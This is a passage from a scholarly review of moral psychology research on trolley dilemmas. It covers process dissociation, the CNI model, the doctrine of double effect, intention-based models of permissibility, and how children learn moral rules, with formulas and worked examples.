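Greene objected in a letter, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment does not deny …* (2023). His main point, stated in the full title, is that his theory leaves room for compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, the team behind the war dilemma plus one new colleague, responded in *Reply to Greene* (2023). They report that Greene also said his theory allows judgments to respond to incentives, and that he cited a paper on how people combine aversive emotions with assessments of outcomes.

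Cosmides and colleagues answer that the theory has to explain why people's compromises are consistent, not just why people make them. They say responding to incentives is not enough, because their simulated participants did that and still committed many violations. They add that the paper Greene cited never discusses compromises and gives no way to work out how many civilians should die.

Greene is right that his general theory is compatible with the result. As *On the Wrong Track* (Kahane, 2012) describes it, the theory traces deontological judgments to automatic processing and utilitarian ones to controlled processing, and neither claim implies that people cannot strike a balance. The idea that prohibitions are non-negotiable does imply this, and the war dilemma is strong evidence against that idea, at least for bombing. Cosmides and colleagues are also right that a theory doesn't explain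 compromises merely by permitting them. But they go too far in saying that no version of the dual-process theory could explain consistent compromises. Someone who combined her emotional reaction and her view of the outcomes in a steady way could make consistent compromises.

### From governments at war to personal killing

Guzmán and colleagues expected the war dilemma to trigger Greene's alarm if anything would, because the bombing harms other people, uses their deaths as a means and is avoidable, and because the bombing of civilians in the Second World War caused moral outrage. But Dale and Gawronski, in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, note that Greene thinks personal force strongly influences deontological judgments about trolley cases. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* likewise associates the alarm with cases such as the footbridge, which would require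 the respondent to touch the victim. Greene could reasonably reply that the war dilemma barely triggered the alarm, since participants only chose from a list what a foreign government should do.

The dilemmas also differ morally, because a person who refuses to push the man kills nobody, while a government that refuses to bomb cities goes on killing enemy soldiers. In the baseline version these are young conscripts, "desperate to return to their families". Someone who believes it is always wrong to kill people who have been forced to fight would find every option forbidden, but the survey gave her no way to say so. She might choose a compromise as the least terrible option without giving up her belief. The compromises are therefore evidence against a special ban on killing civilians, but not against a general ban on killing innocent people.

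The instructions may also have made compromises more likely. They introduced the mixed strategy as a "third approach" and encouraged participants to report what they felt was right even if they thought something else. An absolutist who felt torn could have followed these instructions and chosen a compromise she would reject on principle.

A closer test would offer a compromise in the footbridge case. Suppose three trolleys are each heading for five people, and the bystander can stop each trolley by pushing a different man. An absolutist would push nobody. Someone who gives killing a constant weight would push all three men or none, whatever that weight is. If many people chose to push one or two, that would be much better evidence that they will compromise about killing with their own hands.

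## Separating norms, consequences and a preference for inaction

A bystander who doesn't push anyone off the footbridge may accept the rule against killing, may not care how many people the trolley kills, or may be reluctant to intervene in anything, perhaps because staying out of it seems impartial. The usual dilemmas can't separate these explanations, because following the rule always means doing nothing and saving more people always means acting.

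Some psychologists therefore add cases that break this pattern. If someone would push a man whether it saved five people or nobody, she isn't basing her choice on the results. If she does nothing even when a norm requires her to act, the norm doesn't explain her inaction.

### Process dissociation

In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied a technique called process dissociation to moral dilemmas, using two versions of each dilemma. In the incongruent version, harming someone breaks a norm but leads to a better outcome. For example, a doctor can stop a deadly epidemic with a vaccine that will kill a few patients. In the congruent version, the harm would do too little good to justify it, so the norm and the outcome both count against it.

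The method assumes that the outcome settles a person's answer with probability U. If it doesn't, she refuses to do harm with probability D, and otherwise she accepts the harm:

- P(refuse, congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D
- P(refuse, incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, the utilitarian score. Dividing the second line by 1 − U gives D, the deontological score. Someone who refuses harm in 80% of congruent dilemmas and 50% of incongruent ones has a U of 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 and a D of 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71.

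Suppose a second person refuses harm in 50% of congruent dilemmas and 40% of incongruent ones. She accepts harm in incongruent dilemmas, the standard kind, more often than the first person, so the usual method would rate her as more utilitarian. But her U is only 0.10, because her answers hardly depend on whether the harm does any good. Her D is 0.44. People with psychopathic traits tend to have this profile. In his exchange with Kahane, Conway reports that antisocial traits go with lower scores on both measures, especially the deontological one, while people who care a lot about being moral score high on both.

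Researchers still use the method. *Effects of Money on Utilitarian and Deontological Inclinations in Moral Judgments* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a word task about money raised U but did not reliably change D, although a study with 102 participants could easily have missed a small change. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from duties or from outcomes. The duty-based chatbot raised only D, the outcome-based one raised only U, and both effects were still present two weeks later.

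The formulas show roughly how people's answers changed. If only D rises, people refuse harm more often, whether or not it would do good. If only U rises, they refuse harm less often when it would do good and more often when it wouldn't. Either way, one session with a chatbot changed the scores, so a high D is not evidence of a fixed commitment.

### Four versions of each dilemma

Process dissociation can't detect a reluctance to act, because the norm always favours doing nothing. Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017), added dilemmas in which a norm requires action, usually to stop somebody else from doing harm. Their CNI model is named after consequences, norms and inaction. One of their dilemmas concerns a surgeon, and the last column shows how many of the 201 people in their first study found the act acceptable:

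| Act | Norm favours | Outcome favours | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a patient for his organs, when this does more good than harm | Not acting | Acting | 26% |
| Kill him, when this does more harm than good | Not acting | Not acting | 20% |
| Stop another surgeon from killing him, when stopping it does more good than harm | Acting | Acting | 78% |
| Stop the other surgeon, when stopping it does more harm than good | Acting | Not acting | 67% |

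The model arranges the three influences in a tree. With probability C, the better outcome settles the answer. If it doesn't, the norm settles it with probability N. If neither does, the person chooses inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I, so an I of 0.5 means no preference for either. In the first row, two branches lead to killing the patient:

P(kill) = C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

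*On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020) lists the estimates from all eight original studies, each with about 190 participants and 24 dilemmas. The table below shows the estimates from three of them. The last column is the predicted share of participants who accept harm in a standard dilemma, calculated with the formula.

| Group | C | N | I | Accept harm |
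|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 55% |
| Women | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 45% |
| Low mental load | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 52% |
| High mental load | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 44% |
| Low psychopathy | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 46% |
| High psychopathy | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 54% |

The model predicts that women refuse in 55% of standard dilemmas. The norm branch, (1 − C) × N, accounts for 26 percentage points of this, and the inaction branch for the other 29. For men the figures are 12 and 33. So on this model, fewer than half of the refusals in either group come from the norm. The rest come from the inaction branch, where the choice is nearly random because I is near 0.5.

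The high-psychopathy group accepts more harm than the low-psychopathy group because its sensitivity to norms (N) is zero, even though its sensitivity to consequences (C) is only half as large. Mental load also seems to work differently than the dual-process account suggests. It made people more reluctant to act, but its effect on C was too small to be reliable. Critics reply that a single dilemma produced most of the load effect. In another study, asking people what they would do, instead of what is acceptable, raised the preference for inaction (I) from 0.44 to 0.58 and lowered N from 0.32 to 0.23. A count of refusals alone would not have shown these opposite changes.

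### Whose norm, and whose better outcome?

In the first study, about 30% of answers to congruent dilemmas, in which the norm and the better outcome favor the same choice, went against both. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, call these answers "perverse" and suspect that many came from people who did not share the researchers' view of the norm or of the better outcome. For example, in one dilemma a hospital director must decide whether to use a drug that will stop a deadly virus from spreading but kill an infected volunteer. A participant who thinks of quarantine will see no reason to use the drug.

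Baron and Goodwin gave 100 people two of the original dilemmas and three new ones, and asked which option had the better outcome and whether a moral rule favoured either. Between 26% and 40% of answers to the congruent versions of the original dilemmas were perverse by the researchers' classification, but only 4% to 9% were by the participants' own. People who answered quickly gave more perverse answers, so carelessness probably explains some of them.

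The drop is less impressive than it looks, because someone who first picks an option and then decides that the rule must favour it will never seem perverse by her own judgments. Baron and Goodwin found signs of this in their second experiment. The rule and the outcome were supposed to favour opposite options in every conflict case, but participants' judgments of the two had a positive correlation of 0.37.

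Gawronski and colleagues reply that their model describes patterns of answers, and that people can conform to a norm without thinking about it. They add that N was above zero in every group except people high in psychopathy, and that the model fitted the data in 21 of 23 published studies. They accept that one dilemma, about paying a ransom, was unsuitable. Changing its norm made no difference in six of the eight original studies and had the opposite of the intended effect in the other two. Dropping the dilemma changed the statistical conclusion for only one of 24 comparisons.

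The good fit is weak evidence about norms. The model uses three parameters to explain four percentages, so the fit tests only one condition, that a better outcome raises acceptance of an act by the same amount, C, whether the norm forbids or requires the act. Data can meet this condition even if participants have different norms in mind. One of the dilemmas doesn't meet it. In the first study, a better outcome raised approval of torturing a suspect by 49 points, but approval of reporting a partner who tortures one by only 24. The increase was larger for torture than for reporting in all eight studies. Some of the other dilemmas show the opposite difference, so averaging across dilemmas hides the mismatch.

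Baron and Goodwin also object to treating reluctance to act as separate from deontology, because "first, do no harm" is a deontological rule that mostly forbids actions. Gawronski and colleagues agree that one can see it this way, but want to keep the two separate because they lead to different answers when a norm requires action.

Baron's earlier experiments suggest that a dislike of acting does not fully explain people's choices in dilemmas. In one that he ran with Ilana Ritov, people were reluctant to vaccinate children if the vaccine would kill some of them. They were much less reluctant if those children would have died of the disease anyway, even though vaccinating was still an action and the numbers were the same. In other dilemmas, a rule conflicts with a good outcome, but following the rule does not mean doing nothing. For instance, a witness has sworn to tell the truth, but doing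 so would help convict an innocent man, and staying silent would break the law. People who followed the rule in cases like this were also more likely to refuse in sacrificial dilemmas, which suggests that an attachment to rules explains some of those refusals.

### Which comes first in the tree

The CNI tree puts consequences before norms, so N applies only to answers that consequences have not already settled. A tree with norms first fits any data equally well, but the estimates change. Baron and Goodwin show this with an invented example in which two groups differ equally in how much norms and consequences affect their answers. With consequences first, C falls from 0.40 in one group to 0.20 in the other, and N falls from 0.67 to 0.25. With norms first, the values for C and N swap, so whichever influence comes second seems to differ more between the groups.

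When Gawronski and colleagues re-estimated all eight studies with norms first, 21 of the 24 comparisons led to the same statistical conclusion, and none of the reliable differences changed direction. The relative sizes of the differences are less certain. In the second study, women scored 0.14 higher than men on N and 0.07 higher on C. With norms first, the gaps were 0.09 on N and 0.12 on C. The data therefore don't show whether women differ from men mainly in their concern for norms or for outcomes.

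### Unequal norms and undecided people

Both versions of the tree assume that a norm against killing and a norm that requires stopping a killing are equally likely to determine an answer. Baron and Goodwin thought the second norm must be weaker, partly because stopping a colleague has drawbacks of its own. Hennig and Hütter prefer a model that leaves out norms requiring action and instead compares cases where harm happens by default with cases where it doesn't.

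Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, in *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, tested the assumption by letting 486 people skip a dilemma if they were undecided. This extra answer let them estimate a separate N for each kind of norm. N was 0.16 higher for the norm that requires action, the reverse of what Baron and Goodwin's argument implies. Perhaps people who are asked whether someone may veto a plan infer that something is wrong with it. C also varied between versions. A model with separate parameters predicted answers better than one with a single C and a single N, although neither fit the data fully.

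In *Norm conflicts and morality*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) then turned to people who feel torn. In the CNI tree, the chance that neither the outcome nor the norm settles the answer is (1 − C) × (1 − N), whether the two conflict or agree. In their proposed tree, people facing an incongruent dilemma may notice the conflict. Those who do either skip the question or resolve the conflict, favouring the outcome with probability C / (C + N). With a C of 0.2 and an N of 0.3, they would favour the outcome in 40% of the conflicts they resolve. In the older trees, the strength of the norm makes no difference once the outcome has settled an answer. In the new tree, the resolution depends on the relative strength of both, which is closer to weighing.

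In their experiments, conflict was more common in some versions than in others, which the CNI tree can't explain. They recommend letting people opt out when they feel torn. This supports Flanigan and Si's argument for an "undecided" option.

### What the norm parameter measures

N is the probability, across a set of dilemmas, that a norm determines the answer when the outcome does not. An N of 0.33 for a group might mean that everyone sometimes follows the norm or that a minority always does. Estimates for individuals require more dilemmas than the original 24. With 48, two halves of the test agreed moderately well on C and N (0.65 and 0.67) but poorly on I (0.35).

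Even when measured perfectly, neither N nor D is a weight, because neither measures how many lives would outweigh the norm. Suppose a woman gives killing an extra weight of 10 and answers ten pairs of dilemmas. Five lives are at stake in half of the incongruent versions and twenty in the other half. She refuses to kill in all the congruent versions and in the incongruent ones with five lives at stake, so U is 0.5 and D is 0.5/0.5 = 1. An absolutist who always refuses has a U of 0, and her D is also 1. In the CNI model, N is 1 for anyone who never goes against both the norm and the better outcome at once, as long as C is below 1. That includes a person who breaks the norm in nine out of ten dilemmas where the two conflict.

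A person who follows a constraint can also have a modest N. Suppose a surgeon believes she must never kill, but should otherwise do whatever has the best results. Her rule against killing is a side constraint in Nozick's sense. She never kills a patient, and she stops a colleague from killing one only when this leads to the better outcome. If she answers equally many dilemmas of each of the four versions, the best-fitting CNI parameters are a C of 0.33, an N of 0.50 and an I of 1. The model then predicts that she will kill the patient in a third of the cases where killing would do more good than harm. A researcher who looked at her answers alone would notice that they fit the model badly, but in a pooled sample, other people's answers could easily hide the misfit.

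## Intention and double effect: models of judgments about means and side effects

In the CNI model, the researchers decide in advance which norm applies to each dilemma. Under the doctrine of double effect, which norm applies depends on the agent's plan. Two people can throw identical switches and cause identical deaths when only one of them is using the victim as a means. A weighted model can include a penalty for using someone as a means, but the modeller then needs a way to tell when an agent has done so.

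### Ned and Oscar

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, gave moral dilemmas to about 5,000 website visitors. Among those who read a version of the switch case first, 89% thought that a passenger may turn a train onto one person to save five. Only 11% thought that a man may shove someone off a footbridge to save five. But besides using the victim as a means, shoving involves physical contact and creates a new threat instead of redirecting an existing one.

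Hauser and colleagues therefore wrote a more closely matched pair of cases. Ned and Oscar can each turn a train onto a side track that loops back towards the five. A man on Ned's loop is heavy enough to stop the train. Oscar's loop has a heavy object that will stop it, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. Only Ned needs the man to be there to save the five. Different people judged the two cases, and 56% thought that Ned may throw the switch, compared with 72% for Oscar. If the two groups were alike, at least 16% of people would accept Oscar's act and reject Ned's. The gap appeared in all sixteen subgroups that were large enough to test, including people who had and hadn't studied moral philosophy.

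When the same people judged both cases in one session, only 5.8% gave different answers, probably because the two texts were almost identical. Hauser and colleagues then wrote to people who had judged only one of the cases and had either rejected Ned's act or accepted Oscar's. About 20 weeks later, 33% of the 207 who replied gave the opposite answer to the other case, as the doctrine recommends. The selection makes this figure hard to interpret, since anyone whose opinion had changed over time would also have seemed to follow the doctrine. But it is roughly what we would expect from the first answers. If nobody draws the distinction in reverse, the 16% who accept Oscar's act but reject Ned's make up 36% of those who reject Ned's and 22% of those who accept Oscar's.

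### A rule that people cannot state

Hauser and colleagues asked people who had accepted the action in one case of a pair but not in the other to justify the difference. They used a generous standard, counting any answer that named a factual difference between the two stories as adequate. They excluded blank answers and answers that added new assumptions. Of the remaining 330 people who had accepted turning the train but not shoving the man, only 30% gave an adequate justification. For the Ned and Oscar pair, 3 out of 23 did.

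The legal scholar John Mikhail thinks that people apply moral rules as they apply the grammar of their language, without being able to say what the rules are. In his theory, as Gold, Pulford and Colman (2013) explain in *Your Money or Your Life*, the mind first turns a story into a structured description of what the agent does. It then applies two tacit legal rules, a prohibition of intentional battery and the principle of double effect. *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) quotes his version of double effect. An otherwise forbidden act may be permissible if the agent does not directly intend the forbidden act itself, intends the good effects but not the bad ones, does more good than harm, and has no morally better alternative.

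Hitting the man is battery in both cases. Oscar meets the conditions because his plan doesn't require hitting the man and five lives outweigh one. Ned fails the first condition. An act that causes harm only as a side effect can also fail if the harm is out of proportion to the benefit. When Mikhail asked whether a bystander may turn a train onto a man to save five million dollars' worth of railway equipment, nobody said yes.

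Read strictly, these rules forbid Ned's action because it uses a person as a means, and saving more people would not make it permissible. But more than half of Hauser and colleagues' respondents judged it permissible, which is hard to explain if everyone has a tacit rule against it.

### How much physical contact adds

Feltz and May combined 101 studies with 24,058 participants to find out how much it matters whether a harm is a means or a side effect. They compared studies in which the agent touches the victim in the means case, as on the footbridge, with studies in which nobody touches anyone. The first two rows of this table are in standard deviations:

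| Type of answer | Gap with contact | Gap without contact |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, same people judge both cases | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Ratings, different people judge each case | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Yes or no (odds ratio) | about 7 | 2.2 |

(Feltz and May print an odds ratio of 19.48 for contact, but the confidence interval beside it implies about 7, so 19.48 is probably a misprint.) An odds ratio of 2.2 would raise acceptance from 56% for a means to 74% for a side effect, which is close to the gap between Ned and Oscar. Some studies found no gap. In one, 89% accepted each act, and in another, 77% did. Feltz and May think such studies were too small to detect a small but real effect.

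Their comparison shows that contact matters, but not how. In the studies with contact, the agent touches the victim only in the means case, so they compare pushing a man with something like pulling a lever. If *v* is the penalty for using someone and *f* the penalty for physical force, the studies with contact measure *v* and *f* together, while the others measure *v* alone. To find out whether the penalties add up, researchers also need a case with contact but no use of the victim, such as knocking somebody off a bridge while running to reach a switch.

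Feltz and May cite experiments from 2009 in which Joshua Greene and his colleagues found that personal force and use as a means interact. Greene concludes that the two are parts of a single reaction to typical acts of violence. If he is right, a model that gives each feature its own weight and adds them up is wrong whatever the weights are. But contact may just help people notice that the agent is using the victim. Another possible explanation is that people see a stronger causal link between an act and its result when the act involves personal force, as *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* reports.

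Gold and colleagues varied the harm instead. Each of their 546 participants read one of ten stories set in a mine, in which Peter can save five miners from a runaway trolley at the expense of one. Depending on the story, the trolley would kill the miners, cut off their legs, break their legs, bruise them badly or damage only their rucksacks. Nearly everyone thought it acceptable for Peter to pull a lever, whatever the harm. Most thought it wrong to push a miner off a bridge, even to spare five others from bruises. When only rucksacks were at risk, 70% saw nothing wrong with pushing one off the bridge, compared with 92% for pulling the lever.

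If people apply a fixed penalty to pushing somebody, they should find the push harder to justify when only bruises are at stake, because pushing then does less good. Gold and colleagues found no reliable difference among the four kinds of injury. That result fits both a penalty that grows with the harm and a rule against attacking people, but neither explains why more people objected to pushing a rucksack than to pulling the lever.

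Perhaps people care about what the agent acts on. Waldmann and Dieterich (2007) found that people are more willing to minimise deaths when the agent redirects the threat than when he moves the victim. Ned, like the bystander at the switch, acts on the train. This would explain why Ned gets so much more approval than the man who shoves, but it would not explain the smaller gap between Ned and Oscar.

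### Intention as a difference to the plan

*Why Moral Judgments Change* argues that theories of trolley judgments are hard to refute if they predict only which of two cases people will judge more favorably. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) offer a model that also predicts how large the difference will be. The model defines intention precisely and treats it as one influence on judgments of permissibility.

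The model represents a decision as a causal diagram. In the switch case, the diagram runs from the decision to the track the trolley takes, then to the people the trolley hits, the people who die, and finally how much the agent values their lives. Suppose that each life counts as 1 and that acting subtracts 0.1. Throwing the switch scores 5 − 1 − 0.1 = 3.9 and doing nothing scores 0, so the agent throws it.

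The model identifies which of the foreseen outcomes she intended by deleting part of the diagram and recomputing her plan. If her plan changes, she intended the deleted part. Without the harm to the man on the side track, throwing the switch scores 4.9. She would still throw it, so his death is a side effect. Without the five people on the main track, throwing it scores −1.1 and she would not do it, so she intended to save them.

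In Ned's case, the train stops only because it hits the man. If the model deletes the collision, the train continues round the loop to the five and Ned has no reason to throw the switch, so he intends the train to hit the man. If the model deletes only the man's death, so that the train hits him and he survives, Ned still throws the switch, so he doesn't intend to kill him. But hardly anyone would accept the excuse that Ned meant the train to hit the man but not to kill him. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid it by asking whether the agent intended any harm, and a collision with a train is surely harm.

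The test gives the same answer in the footbridge case, though they do not work through it. Pushing the heavy man saves nobody unless the trolley hits him, so the agent intends the collision and not the death.

The test applies to whole plans, so it can also excuse an act that looks terrible on its own. Suppose a trolley is heading for one person, and a switch would send it towards five others. A second switch can then turn it onto an empty track before it reaches them. Someone throws the first switch intending to throw the second as well, so her plan kills nobody. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expected people to approve of the plan but had not yet tested the prediction.

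### Inferring what the agent wanted

In the model so far, the agent's values are given, but an observer usually has to guess them from what the agent does. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of someone who raises her hand and hits a person getting up from a chair. People may judge her more harshly if she meant to hit the person than if she was eager to answer a question.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use inverse planning. Their model simulates many possible agents, computes what each would do, and keeps those whose plan matches what the real agent did. The researchers assume that malice is rare, and in the fitted version one simulated agent in ten wants to kill as many people as possible.

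In a simplified example, nine agents in ten are well-meaning and choose to save the larger group five times out of six. The tenth is malicious and chooses to save the smaller group five times out of six. If Hank turns a trolley away from five people and onto one, the probability that he is malicious is (0.1 × 1/6) / (0.1 × 1/6 + 0.9 × 5/6), or about 2%. If he turns it away from one person and onto five, the probability is 36%.

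The last step combines the probability *p* that the agent intended harm with *d*, the number of lives saved minus the number lost:

- intention score = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(0.3 − *p*)))
- outcome score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3*d*))
- permissibility = 0.8 × intention score + 0.2 × outcome score

Here are the results for Hank and for someone who certainly intends to hit the victim:

| Act | *p* | *d* | Intention score | Outcome score | Permissibility |
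|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: kill one, save five | 0.022 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Switch: kill five, save one | 0.357 | −4 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Loop or footbridge: kill one, save five | 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.16 |

The first and last figures are close to the 89% and 11% that Hauser and colleagues found for the switch and the footbridge. But 56% of their respondents accepted Ned's act, and the model gives him the same 16% as the man who shoves, because their plans have the same structure. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did not fit their numbers to either case, so other numbers might fit the responses better on average. But without an additional feature, such as physical force, the model would still give both acts the same figure.

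### What the experiment tested

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 100 people about eleven versions of the switch case. In every version an agent named Hank threw the switch, and each track held either his brother or one, two or five strangers. Participants said whether this was permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it to save those on the main track. They also placed Hank on a scale from believing that all lives count equally to believing that only loved ones count.

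People approved more when Hank saved more lives and took fewer. They approved less if he killed his brother than if he killed a stranger, and saving his brother became less acceptable as the number of strangers he killed rose. They most suspected him of wanting to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when his brother was the victim. The model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the average answers, and a simpler version with three free parameters instead of five reached 0.95. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues graph the predictions of two rival models, one based only on inferred intention and the other only on the number of lives.

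This fit is impressive, but it isn't evidence for double effect, because in all eleven versions the deaths on the side track do nothing to help the people on the main track. The versions differ in how much reason the observer has to suspect malice or favouritism. For the difference between means and side effects, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues rely on earlier findings that people approve less of throwing the switch in the loop case.

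Like the Moral Machine's averages, the formula reveals little about how individuals judge. It would fit equally well if 80% of people considered only the agent's intention and the other 20% considered only the number of lives.

Although the formula is a weighted sum, intended harm works almost like a constraint. The outcome score cannot exceed 1, so if the agent certainly intends harm, permissibility cannot rise above 0.21, however many people she saves. That is too strict, since most of Nichols and Mallon's participants did not think it wrong overall to push a man to save billions. The formula is also too lenient about side effects. If the agent certainly intends no harm, killing five people as a side effect of saving one gets a permissibility of 0.76, though it fails the doctrine's requirement that the good outweigh the harm.

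### Bad trade-offs look intentional

There is good evidence that people judge intention before permissibility. Cushman and Young (2011) found that whether a harm is a means or a side effect influences moral judgments mainly by changing the intentions people attribute to the agent, and that it also changes nonmoral judgments. *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics* similarly treats intent, outcome and causal role as separate inputs to judgments of wrongness and blame.

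The inputs are not independent, though. In an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, the head of a company starts a programme to raise profits and says he doesn't care how it affects the environment. People say that he harmed the environment intentionally if the programme damages it, but not that he helped it intentionally if the programme improves it. The deletion test treats both effects alike, because he would have started the programme without either effect. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) formalises this asymmetry in a model where inferred intent depends directly on whether the result is good or bad.

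*Unjustified side effects were strongly intended* (2017) found, across three experiments with 660 people, that harms seemed more intentional when they lacked a good justification. If a model has separate weights for intention and lives, the weight on intention will therefore include some of the effect of a bad trade-off. This matters less for Ned and Oscar, because each kills one person to save five.

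Engelmann and Waldmann, in *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects*, kept the causal structure the same and varied the benefit. In one story, a prime minister diverts a river to help one village, and ten people in another village die of thirst as a side effect. The diversion helps 1, 5, 20 or 100 people, either by saving their lives or making healthy people healthier. Other stories replaced the people with animals or plants. The 432 participants thought the act more justified when it helped more individuals, but their judgments depended far more on whether it saved lives or merely improved them.

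Engelmann and Waldmann explain this with a weighted model that values changes of state instead of lives. Suppose that a village of 100 has a value of 0 if everyone is dead, 30 if they are critically ill, 80 if they are well and 90 if they are thriving, and that the ten deaths count as a loss of 40. Saving the village moves it from critical to well, a gain of 50, and prevents a fall from critical to dead, worth another 30. The total of 80 outweighs the deaths. Improving the life of a healthy village is worth only 10, which is less than the loss from the deaths. They returned to such trade-offs in *How to weigh lives* (2022). In *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*, Engelmann (2022) reports that a model based on people's own valuations predicted their judgments well in two experiments.

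A weighted model does well when every harm is a side effect. But participants held the prime minister equally responsible for the ten deaths whether she helped one person or a hundred, so they did not base every judgment on the balance of benefits.

### Both switches at once

If the difference between means and side effects reflects a settled principle, people should keep to it when they see both cases together. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017) tested this with 300 people in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*. One group could divert a runaway boxcar, killing one workman and saving three. Another could open a trap door that would drop a workman in front of the boxcar, killing him and saving five. A third group faced both emergencies and had time to use only one switch.

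| Choice | Seen alone | Seen together |
|---|---|---|
| Divert (save three) | 75.5% | 18.1% |
| Drop (save five) | 41% | 45% |
| Do nothing | 24.5% or 59% | 37.2% |

Diverting was much more popular than dropping the man when people saw one case, but the preference reversed when they saw both. Dropping the man saves two more people than diverting does, so someone who subtracts only a small penalty for using a person should prefer it.

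But the unequal numbers don't explain the whole change. If the groups were alike, at least 34.5% of people would divert and refuse to drop when they saw each case alone. These people think diverting is better than doing nothing and dropping is worse, so they should divert when both switches are in reach, whether they obey a constraint against using people or subtract a large penalty for it. Only 18.1% of the third group did. In a second experiment that also asked what people would do, the figures were 46% and 23%. So in each experiment, at least about half of the people who had seemed to follow the doctrine must have judged differently once they saw the alternative.

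In the second experiment, the third group also said what they would do if their first choice were unavailable. Of the 30 people who had first chosen to do nothing, 19 then chose to drop the man and nine chose to divert the boxcar. Someone who refuses to kill and also accepts double effect should have chosen to divert it, as the lesser wrong.

Barak-Corren and colleagues think that when two intuitions conflict, people look for a principle they can put into words. "Save the most lives" and "do no harm" are easy to state, but most people cannot explain why a means is worse than a side effect. Alternatively, the comparison may have drawn attention to the numbers, just as seeing two officials side by side made Bartels's students more willing to approve of the vaccine. Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) suggest that one dilemma can highlight part of the causal structure of the next, and note that such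 effects can be strong enough to override other influences on moral judgment. A version in which both switches save five people would help separate these explanations, because abandoning the distinction between means and side effects would then save no additional lives.

### A penalty or a prohibition

The results show that not everyone follows a ban on using people as a means. Most people accept Ned hitting the man, and about two in five would open the trap door. A minority may still follow such a ban, while others count using someone as a means against an action without forbidding it, or see no difference between means and side effects.

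Raising the number of lives would help here, as it would for the switch and the footbridge. If people apply a penalty, more lives should multiply the odds of approval by about the same factor for Ned and Oscar. If that factor were four, approval would rise from 72% to 91% for Oscar and from 56% to 84% for Ned. If the people who reject Ned's act are obeying a constraint, approval should stay near 56% for Ned while it rises for Oscar. The similar increases that *Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level* found for the switch and the footbridge favour a penalty, but only up to fifteen lives. Each participant would have to judge both cases, preferably some weeks apart, since people who see them together tend to stop distinguishing between them.

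Researchers could also vary how much the agent needs the victim. Suppose the object behind the man on the loop has only some chance of stopping the train by itself, while the man's body is certain to stop it. With the scores used earlier, the collision counts as a side effect under the deletion test as long as that chance is above 2%, because even a small chance of saving five people is worth throwing a switch. Below 2%, the man counts as a means. A person who applies a penalty might increase it steadily as the object becomes less reliable, and saving more lives would then make up for greater reliance on the man. Someone with a rule against using people needs a point at which relying on him counts as using him, and adding more people to the main track should not change that point.

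## Inferring moral rules from examples and judgments

Mikhail thinks people apply tacit rules such as double effect, yet hardly any parents explain to a child how a means differs from a side effect. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) note in *Rational learners and parochial norms* that recorded conversations suggest young children mostly hear injunctions such as "no!" and "don't!". Mikhail concludes that people are born with a moral faculty that lets them acquire such rules. The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues think that ordinary statistical learning could be enough. In Nichols's account, a child learns which acts a rule covers, whereas in Kleiman-Weiner's theory she infers her relatives' weights and so learns how much each consideration counts.

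### How three examples narrow a rule

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) bases its account on the "size principle", which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn words. *Learning Moral Rules* (Lopez, 2018) gives the example of children aged three or four who hear a new word. If they hear it applied to one Dalmatian, they extend it to dogs in general, but if they hear it applied to three Dalmatians, they extend it only to Dalmatians. Both meanings fit the examples, but if the word meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence that all three were Dalmatians.

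The same reasoning applies to rules. Suppose a narrow rule forbids four kinds of act, and a wide rule forbids those four and four more. A child sees adults object to three violations, all of which fall under the narrow rule. If each example is a random draw from the acts that the true rule forbids, the probabilities are:

- Narrow rule: (1/4)³ = 1/64
- Wide rule: (1/8)³ = 1/512

The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 2³, or 8 to 1. A child who began by thinking the two rules equally likely should now be 89% confident of the narrow one. But a single violation from the other four kinds would eliminate the narrow rule, however many earlier examples had fitted it.

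Nichols, in *Rational rules*, calls a rule "act-based" if it forbids producing a certain result but doesn't forbid allowing it to happen. A rule that forbids both is wider. Lopez imagines adults scolding a child more harshly for taking another child's cookie than for failing to share his own. After a few such episodes, the child may infer a general distinction between doing and allowing. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains how the argument extends to double effect. Making a classmate cry to create a diversion is intentional, while making her cry by setting off the fire alarm may be a side effect. A child who sees only intentional cases should prefer a rule against causing tears intentionally, because it is narrower than a rule against causing them knowingly.

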